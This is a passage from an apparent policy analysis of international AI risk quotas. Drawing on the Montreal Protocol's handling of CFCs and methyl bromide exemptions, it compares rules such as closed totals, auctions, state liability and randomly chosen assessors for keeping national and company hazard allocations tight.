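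On the other hand, State A could do that alone in an open budget, whereas a world body would need the support of other states and would probably have to decide in front of them. States without a developer would have seats, and they have little to gain from larger quotas. How much their votes counted would depend on the body's constitution. Trager and colleagues list weighted voting, permanent seats and decisions by consensus as ways to keep powerful states participating. Each would give those states more say over their own companies' limits. The IAEA, for example, reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

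A developer that wanted an advantage over the other five would lobby for a different way of dividing the total. It might ask for quotas in proportion to past computing, or for generous credit for the safeguards it already used. Its government would do the same sums for the whole country, because anyone can add up the quotas of the developers in each state:

| Rule for dividing 0.60 points | State A | State B | State C |
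|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quota for each developer | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The same, after State C sets up a second developer | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Equal quota for each owner, if State B's government owns both of its developers | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| In proportion to past computing, if developers in A, B and C did 70, 25 and 5 percent of it | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Negotiations over the rule would therefore resemble negotiations over national shares. State C could gain 0.07 points by sponsoring a new company. State A would argue for a rule based on past computing, and State B would have to decide whether to keep its developers in public ownership. The total is 0.60 in every row, so these disputes would affect who may take risks but not the total risk allowed, as long as the states fixed the ceiling first and did not raise it to reach agreement.

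### The six developers and their governments

State C is the easiest case. It has one developer and perhaps no regulator able to assess it, so the state could ask the world body to inspect the developer, much as Trager and colleagues suggest for smaller countries. The state would also have reason to enforce the results, because outside certification would help its company sell abroad.

Suppose one of State A's three developers creates a hazard of 0.15, exceeding its quota by 0.05. Under the EU's rule for gas companies, it would lose twice that excess from its next quota, which would leave it with nothing. State A would then have to shut down one of its most valuable companies for a year on the orders of foreigners. A milder penalty would be easier to accept, but the developer might decide that exceeding its quota was worth the penalty. If State A refused to act, other states could stop buying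 the company's products and the countries that make chips could stop supplying it, but the chips it already had would keep running.

State B has a military project with a hazard of 0.04. Under two-level allocation, only State B's own two companies lose quota to the project. A world body that gave quotas only to companies would leave the project uncounted, and the true total would be 0.64. If it set aside 0.04 for the project before dividing the rest equally, each of the six developers would get about 0.093. Developers in States A and C would then lose quota to State B's military project, and every government would have a reason to ask for a military reserve of its own.

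## Which rules keep quotas tight when governments hand them out?

Quotas stay tight when a fixed total binds every state and neither the government nor the company decides how much risk the company creates. Other safeguards help, but each blocks only some of the ways a government can be generous. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its two-level limits largely held, although some national industries won years of extra use.

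### How the Montreal Protocol divided its limits

The treaty began with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. Each industrialised country had one limit on production and another on consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Both limits started at the country's 1986 level. The original schedule lowered them to 80 percent of that level in 1993 and 50 percent in 1998, and members later agreed to end nearly all CFC production. Developing countries had ten more years.

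A government had little room to raise its limits afterwards. Under the treaty text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, countries could transfer production to each other only if their combined total stayed within the limits. If countries couldn't agree on tighter limits, a two-thirds majority could impose them on everyone. However, a country could add production from plants already under construction or contract to its 1986 figure, subject to a cap on consumption per person.

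Governments then divided the limits among companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave tradable permits to producers and importers in proportion to their 1986 production, according to the FTC's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988), a submission by economists at the US competition regulator. The eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, part of the US code of regulations, still lists each company's allowance in kilograms. For the five main CFCs, the allowances add up as follows:

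| Company | Baseline allowance (million kg a year) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 165.6 | 50% |
| Allied-Signal | 82.1 | 25% |
| Elf Atochem | 52.9 | 16% |
| LaRoche | 28.2 | 9% |
| Total | 328.8 | 100% |

CFC production in the US was about as concentrated as frontier AI is today, so officials could easily have favoured one company. Two features made that harder. EPA based allowances on production in a year that had already passed, so no company could enlarge its allowance by producing more. The allowances were also public, so competitors and other governments could check them.

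The limits worked well for CFCs. Countries had phased out almost 95 percent of CFC use by the late 2000s, as Gareau (2010) reports in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*. Compliance was imperfect, and emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, later rose unexpectedly. *With CFC-11 Success Comes a Time to Reflect (Pt.II)*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, credits the treaty's institutions with a rapid response but says the episode exposed gaps in reporting and enforcement. Scientists could measure the gas in the air without relying on government reports, but nobody can measure AI risk that way.

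### The exemptions for methyl bromide

National industries got much more leeway on methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers inject into the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical uses". The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* counted a use as critical if losing it would cause "a significant market disruption" and growers had no feasible alternative. The treaty's expert panel reviewed whether there were feasible alternatives, but the government seeking an exemption decided for itself whether the market disruption would be significant. The test for CFCs had been stricter, requiring that a use be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society.

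The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by a US federal appeals court, describes how the first US exemption came about:

1. In May 2002 EPA invited methyl bromide users to apply, and its biologists and economists reviewed the applications.
2. In February 2003 the US asked the other members for about 10,000 tonnes.
3. Two expert bodies made recommendations, but in November the members deadlocked.
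4. In March 2004 a special meeting approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new supply, and the rest had to come from stocks.

At the deadlocked meeting, the US delegation warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such treaties. Gareau interprets this as a threat to withdraw. He argues that the US mainly wanted to keep its strawberry growers from losing sales to China and Europe. But some growers did have real difficulties. Canada, which requested small exemptions for two decades, pointed out that, to protect groundwater, one of its provinces had ruled out the main substitutes.

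The exemption almost cancelled the final step of the US phase-out. In 2003 and 2004, the country could produce and import 30 percent of its 1991 baseline of about 25,500 tonnes, according to *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, a US government page. That is about 7,650 tonnes, nearly the same as the new supply members approved for 2005, when the limit was supposed to be zero.

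Members approved further uses later in 2004. The final figures for 2005 appear in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel:

| 2005, tonnes | Requested | Approved | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,754 | 9,553 | 11% |
| European Union | 5,754 | 4,393 | 24% |
| Israel | 1,117 | 1,089 | 2% |
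| Japan | 748 | 748 | 0% |
| Australia | 207 | 147 | 29% |
| All countries | 18,704 | 16,050 | 14% |

Even the approved amounts were too generous in some places. The EU used only 2,530 tonnes, 58 percent of the amount it was approved to use. US companies had 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for the following year. TEAP notes that some of that stock may not have been available to the growers who needed it. But EPA allowed the full amount of new supply without disclosing the size of the stockpile, and also let users without an exemption draw on the stockpile.

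Approved exemptions for industrialised countries still fell every year, from 16,050 tonnes in 2005 to 5,255 in 2009 and 484 in 2014. The US share grew from 60 to 81 percent between 2005 and 2009, and the last US exemption was for 2016. TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026) records that no country requested one in 2026. The limits eventually held, but two decades late, and they never covered methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of goods, which accounted for about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. The equivalent in a risk budget would be activity that the budget doesn't count.

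### Substitutes, trade bans or quotas?

Substitutes probably explain most of the difference between CFCs and methyl bromide. The same treaty covered both, and governments divided their national limits at home. But the largest CFC makers could sell replacements, some of which earned up to ten times as much as CFCs, according to Gareau. Small competitors struggled to keep up, and the three smallest US producers had all been sold by 1989. The companies that made methyl bromide had no substitute to sell, so they defended methyl bromide.

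Tight limits can also raise producers' profits, which gives them less reason to fight the limits. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty* reports that EPA officials estimated cuts in CFC production would raise prices enough to bring producers $7.2 billion in extra profit, though DuPont said it expected no windfall.

Trade measures kept countries from staying outside the treaty. Members could not import CFCs from non-members after one year, or products containing them after about four. Gareau reports that observers see these bans as the treaty's real means of enforcement.

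The quotas still mattered, because without fixed national limits growers would not have needed to apply for exemptions, and other countries would have had no requests to cut. It is hard to say how much the limits contributed, because methyl bromide differed from CFCs both in having a looser exemption test and in lacking substitutes.

AI resembles methyl bromide more than it resembles CFCs, since no safer product offers developers the same profit or governments the same power. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, a forum post, adds that CFC makers sold many other chemicals, while fossil fuel companies have little else to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise have little to sell besides AI, although Google has other products. An AI risk budget would therefore need stronger rules than those that sufficed for CFCs.

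### A closed total and the problem with equal cuts

In the example with States A, B and C, the agreed shares are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 points of hazard a year, and a closed total caps their sum at 0.60. If the states instead claim 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30, the amounts they chose when acting alone in the earlier model, the claims add up to 1.20, twice the cap.

The obvious solution is to cut every claim in the same proportion:

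share = 0.60 × state's claim ÷ all claims

| | Agreed share | Claim | Claim ÷ agreed share | After equal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| State B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| State C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| World | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The total is right again, but State C has gained 0.05 at State A's expense. Under this rule, a state gains whenever it exaggerates by more than the world average, here a factor of two. An honest state does worst, and A would have received 0.18 if it had claimed only its agreed 0.30.

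Next time, A would have to claim 0.70 to get its 0.30 back. That would reduce B to 0.17 and give B a reason to raise its own claim. Claims could keep rising indefinitely, and soon nobody could tell from them how much quota a state needed.

Equal cuts are safer when states can't choose their claims freely. The EU's correction factor, for instance, reduces claims based on common benchmarks. For AI, the better rule is to cut each claim to the state's agreed share. All three states claim 0.20 too much, so each loses 0.20. Reviewers can also judge every claim separately, as they did for methyl bromide. This rewards exaggeration less, if the reviewers can recognise it.

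Exemptions also have to come out of the total. The limit on newly produced methyl bromide for 2005 was zero, so every tonne that members approved was above the limit. If State B wanted an extra 0.05 for a model that its hospitals relied on, under a closed budget it could come only from a reserve within the 0.60 or from another state's share.

A closed total stops governments from adding to the permitted risk, but it requires a treaty that fixes both the ceiling and the shares. Governments can still bargain for larger shares beforehand, understate their companies' hazard, or leave military projects out of the count.

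### A central body that can replace a national figure

If State A submitted a plan for 0.50, a central body with the power to replace national figures could reduce it to 0.30 at once. A body that could only reject the plan would have to wait for A to submit a better one. The European Commission had only that weaker power but still kept totals down because no plan took effect without its approval.

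The rules for methyl bromide also favoured the reviewers, since a country had no exemption until the others agreed to one. Yet the US received most of what it had requested within months of its warning. Formal powers are less effective against a state whose departure would badly damage the treaty, as the departure of either the US or China would damage an AI agreement.

Domestic courts may decline to enforce a central decision. The Montreal Protocol's members had told each government to take existing stocks into account when it allowed new methyl bromide, and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued EPA for failing to do so. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2006 that US courts could not enforce such decisions as law. The judges reasoned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress might then have handed lawmaking power to an international body.

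The same ruling points to a partial solution. When Congress put the treaty into US law, it included "adjustments", the formal changes members use to tighten the limits. NRDC and EPA agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. A legislature could similarly accept certain decisions by an AI body in advance, although the court did not rule on whether this would be constitutional.

Letting a central body replace national figures with its own stops a government from setting too high a total, even where states have not fixed their shares. It does not change the hazard estimates. The rule requires both a treaty and national laws that make the body's figures binding.

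### One formula for every firm

State A could give its AI champion a quota of 0.20 and its other two developers 0.05 each without exceeding its share. A common formula, such as an equal quota of 0.10 for each developer, would prevent this. The states would still have to cap the total, because a common formula could set high quotas for every developer.

Many formulas set quotas from past activity, so the choice of base year is crucial. For CFCs, the US chose 1986 after that year had ended. For methyl bromide in developing countries, members meeting in 1995 chose average consumption in 1995–98, so most of the base period was still to come. Critics feared that countries would use more of the chemical to get a higher limit, and Gareau thinks this probably happened.

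For AI, such a mistake would be dangerous. If next year's hazard determined later quotas, State C's only developer could get a quota of 0.17 instead of 0.10 by doubling its hazard from 0.10 to 0.20 for that year, assuming the other developers stayed at 0.10 each. Unlike an exaggerated claim on paper, the extra hazard would expose the world to more risk.

Basing quotas on a past year avoids that incentive, but it gives the largest quotas to the developers that took the most risk and none to newcomers. Equal quotas avoid both problems but ignore differences in developers' size and usefulness. A government could also push for a criterion that favors its national champion.

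The formula requires international authority over how each state divides its own share. States that accepted this would give up much of the freedom that distinguishes two-level allocation from direct allocation.

### Selling quotas at home

When quotas are free, companies will spend money to get larger ones. The FTC economists warned in 1988 that companies might spend as much on lobbying as the permits were worth. They recommended auctions, in which companies would pay the government for permits and new companies could compete for them. EPA considered auctions and fees for CFCs, but the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, suggested leaving measures against windfall profits to legislation.

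Suppose a quota of 0.10 is worth $10 billion. If State A gives its champion 0.20 instead of 0.10, the company receives quota worth an extra $10 billion, which it would have to pay for at an auction.

As with Plan A's permits, the government would then have its own reason to want more quota. If the price held, State A would earn $30 billion from selling 0.30 points and $50 billion from selling 0.50. A larger supply would lower the price, but the temptation would remain. Auctions are therefore much safer with a closed total than with an open one.

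A rich company could also buy the whole national share to shut out its rivals. For CFCs, the FTC economists suggested letting EPA reassign permits from producers that hoarded them. A limit on how much one developer may hold would serve the same purpose. It is harder to stop a government from quietly returning the money through subsidies or defence contracts.

Requiring governments to sell quotas to their domestic firms mainly stops them from giving quotas free to a favoured company. The rule needs domestic legislation, and other states would have to see the government's payments to its developers to know whether it was refunding the price.

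### Making the state liable

If State A's developers create risk of 0.35 when A's share is 0.30, a liability rule makes A answer for the difference. At Kyoto's penalty rate of 1.3, A would lose 0.065 from its next share and have 0.235 left. The government would have a reason to restrain its national champion, because that firm's excess would reduce the whole country's quota.

As with secret projects, the penalty has to rise as the chance of discovery falls. If we count only quota and ignore delay, the penalty rate of 1.3 makes an overshoot unprofitable when other states discover at least 77 percent of cases (1 ÷ 1.3). If they discover only one case in four, A would have to lose at least four times the excess, or 0.20 for an overshoot of 0.05. Penalties for larger overshoots would soon use up A's entire next share, so heavier penalties would have to take another form, such as trade restrictions.

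Liability is also less useful for catastrophic risk than for emissions. A state can make up for extra carbon dioxide by emitting less later, but after a catastrophe there may be no later period in which to hold it liable.

Making governments pay for excess hazard also gives them a stronger reason to accept low estimates from their companies. Without independent measurement, liability could reduce the reported hazard more than the real one. The rule also requires other states to punish a powerful country, which members of the Montreal Protocol were reluctant to do over methyl bromide used to grow strawberries and tomatoes.

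### Assessors whom neither side chooses

The choice of assessor can loosen a quota even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a developer has a quota of 0.10 and a true hazard of 0.15, and five qualified teams would estimate that hazard at 0.06, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.24. If the developer or government can choose the assessor, it will hire the first team. The developer can then expand until that team's estimate reaches 0.10. If the team keeps underestimating by the same proportion, the true hazard will by then be 0.25, two and a half times the quota.

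A world body could instead choose a team at random each time and pay it from a fee on all developers. The team would still often be wrong, but developers could no longer pick one whose errors suited them. Averaging the results of several teams would reduce the remaining error, except for any error they all shared.

The methyl bromide committee shows why membership matters. It included producers of the chemical who had no plans to sell alternatives. In 1995 most members thought industry could halve production by 2001, but some thought it could end production entirely and others thought it could cut only a few percent. Governments on both sides later cited the committee's apparent bias in their arguments.

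Members now disclose their interests, but people who know a subject well usually have some stake in it. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026), the co-chair Ian Porter, a research professor, reports that he led research on alternatives to methyl bromide. AI assessors would often have worked for a developer or for an organisation that campaigns about the risk. Choosing them by lot from a varied pool would keep one side from selecting all of them, though it would not make them neutral.

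Of the six safeguards, only independent assessors directly address understated hazard. They need access to models, training records and safety tests, and the right to publish figures that the host government dislikes. They can't assess a military project if they are denied access to it.

| Rule | What it stops | What it leaves open | Powers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed total | National quotas that raise the world total | Bargaining over shares, low hazard estimates, uncounted activity | Treaty that fixes the ceiling and the shares |
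| Central power to replace a national figure | Excessive national totals | Low estimates, threats to leave the treaty | Treaty authority and national laws that make the figure binding |
| One formula for all firms | Favours to one domestic developer | High totals, a criterion that suits the champion | Authority over how states divide their shares |
| Sale of quota at home | Free gifts of quota | High totals, hoarding, hidden refunds | Domestic law and open accounts |
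| State liability | Knowing overshoot that others can detect | Low estimates, which it may encourage | Agreed measurements and states willing to punish |
| Assessors chosen by neither side | Selection of lenient assessors | Shared errors, secret projects | Access to developers and the right to publish |
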